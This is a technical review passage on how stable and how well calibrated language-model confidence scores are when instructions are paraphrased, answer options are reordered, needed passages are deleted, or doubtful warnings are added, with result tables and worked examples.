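### Stated confidence under ten instructions

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether confidence scores stay the same when the instruction is reworded. They kept each question fixed and wrote the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared ten kinds of score on 11 models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. To rule out sampling variation, they had the models always choose the most probable token.

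The table gives results averaged over the models for two of the datasets, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (facts about people and things). Movement is the average standard deviation of a score across instructions.

| Score | SciQ: movement | SciQ: AUROC | PopQA: movement | PopQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
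| Probability of "true" | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| SAPLMA, a trained reader of internal signals | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Of these four scores, stated confidence moved least and was the worst at ranking errors. It was also badly calibrated on PopQA, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61. But not every stable score ranks errors poorly, since another score based on token probabilities moved by only 0.01 and 0.02 and had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.86.

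The test was mild because it did not change the question and counted only instructions that produced an equivalent answer. Like CD, the measure would not detect a changed answer given with the same confidence.

Xia and colleagues also simulated a score that knows how hard each question is but ignores the answer. If the chance of a correct answer, $s$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the score equals $s$, then scores have density $2s$ among correct answers and $2(1-s)$ among wrong ones. The AUROC is

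$$\int_0^1 2s\,(2s - s^2)\,ds = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

Such a score is calibrated, ranks errors well and is unaffected by paraphrasing, but it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a real score trained on a model's internal signals. The score was well calibrated and separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its AUROC among different answers to the same question was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B.

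### Reordering the options

Khan and colleagues compared agreement with the original confidence score on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They showed each question to Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B with its answer options in eight orders: four rotations of the original list and four of the reversed list. In each set of four, every option appears once in every position.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
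|---|---|---|
| Questions with more than one answer across the eight orders | 77% | 55% |
| AUROC, top probability in one order | 0.687 | 0.777 |
| AUROC, agreement among four orders | 0.705 | 0.795 |
| AUROC, mean probability over four orders | 0.721 | 0.796 |
| ECE, one order | 0.182 | 0.240 |
| ECE, mean over four orders | 0.032 | 0.084 |

Agreement did slightly better than the original one-order score, unlike in most of the image experiments. But the scores were tested on different answers. The one-order score was used to predict errors in the one-order answers, which were right 49% and 67% of the time, while agreement and averaging were used to predict errors in the combined answers, which were right 55% and 71% of the time. A fairer test would keep the one-order answers and compare how well each score detects their errors. As with images, agreement did no better than averaging the probabilities.

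Reordering the options can add information because the models favour certain positions. Suppose a question has two options, "yes" and "no". The content makes the logit for "yes" 1 higher than the logit for "no", and whichever option comes first gains 2. "Yes" then leads by 3 when it comes first and by −1 when it comes second, which gives it a probability of 0.95 or 0.27. Both orders are needed to separate the effect of content from the effect of position. Averaging the two leads cancels the effect of position and leaves the content's lead of 1, a probability of 0.73.

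The advantage was larger when this bias was strong. After Khan and colleagues rounded the smaller model's weights to 4 bits, the model chose the first position 78% of the time. The AUROC was then 0.560 for the top probability in one order, 0.650 for agreement and 0.658 for the mean.

Even so, many unstable answers already have low confidence. *Maya a1* (2026) divided 951 questions into thirds by a decision model's confidence, averaged across orders. Reordering changed 54% of answers in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third.

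Reordering other parts of a prompt may also affect confidence scores. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that its estimates stayed largely stable under ordinary paraphrases, but not when the evidence was moved elsewhere in the prompt.

### Deleting a needed fact

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested what happens when a model loses the passage it needs. He took 400 passages from SQuAD, with one question each, and cut them from the end in steps until nothing remained. GPT-4o-mini answered every version ten times, and the share of samples giving the most common answer served as the confidence score.

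Without the passage, the questions fell into these groups:

| Answers without the passage | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer every time | 54 | Which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? |
| The same wrong answer every time | 41 | What does AFC stand for? |
| Varied answers, after correct ones with the passage | 175 | What was the theme of Super Bowl 50? |
| Other patterns | 130 | |

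In the first row, the model could answer correctly without the passage, so its confidence did not need to fall. A tester can avoid such cases by using invented facts, like the ferry's crossing time. The second row contains real failures. When asked what AFC stands for, the model answered "American Football Conference" with the passage and named the Asian football body without it, with complete agreement among its answers in both cases.

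Van Buuren also examined 148 questions whose answers depended strongly on the passage. With the full passage, every sample gave the correct answer. Without the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 but agreement among samples fell only to 0.52, so confidence correctly fell but was still too high by 0.47.

He chose questions on which accuracy fell by at least 0.6, which widens this gap. He also required the answers without the passage to vary, which narrows it. He measured this variation by the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples giving answer $k$, and set a minimum of 0.5. This excludes any question on which more than eight of the ten samples agreed, including all 41 consistent errors.

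Van Buuren prefers entropy to agreement as a measure of uncertainty. If ten answers split evenly between two options, agreement is the same as when five answers are identical and the other five all differ, but entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. With half of each passage removed, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and agreement explained 19%. However, entropy isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy to detect over-confidence.

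*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a model that chooses among listed decisions. Deleting an input field that the decision depended on roughly halved accuracy, and mean confidence also fell, as it should, for every such field.

### Confidence that follows the wording

A model may lower its stated confidence because the prompt sounds doubtful, even when no fact is missing. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, left 500 medical exam questions intact but added warnings, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 with every warning, so a large drop in its confidence would have been a fault.

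A second experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". This tests whether a model detects that no listed answer is right, but the question still contains all the evidence, so it can't replace a test that deletes a needed fact.

To separate wording from evidence, a tester can combine both changes. Suppose a model states these average confidences:

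| | No warning | Warning added |
|---|---|---|
| All facts present | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Needed fact deleted | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The warning lowers confidence by about 0.25, and deleting the fact lowers it by at most 0.02. If the tester had always made both changes together, confidence would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.64, and the missing fact would have seemed to cause the drop.
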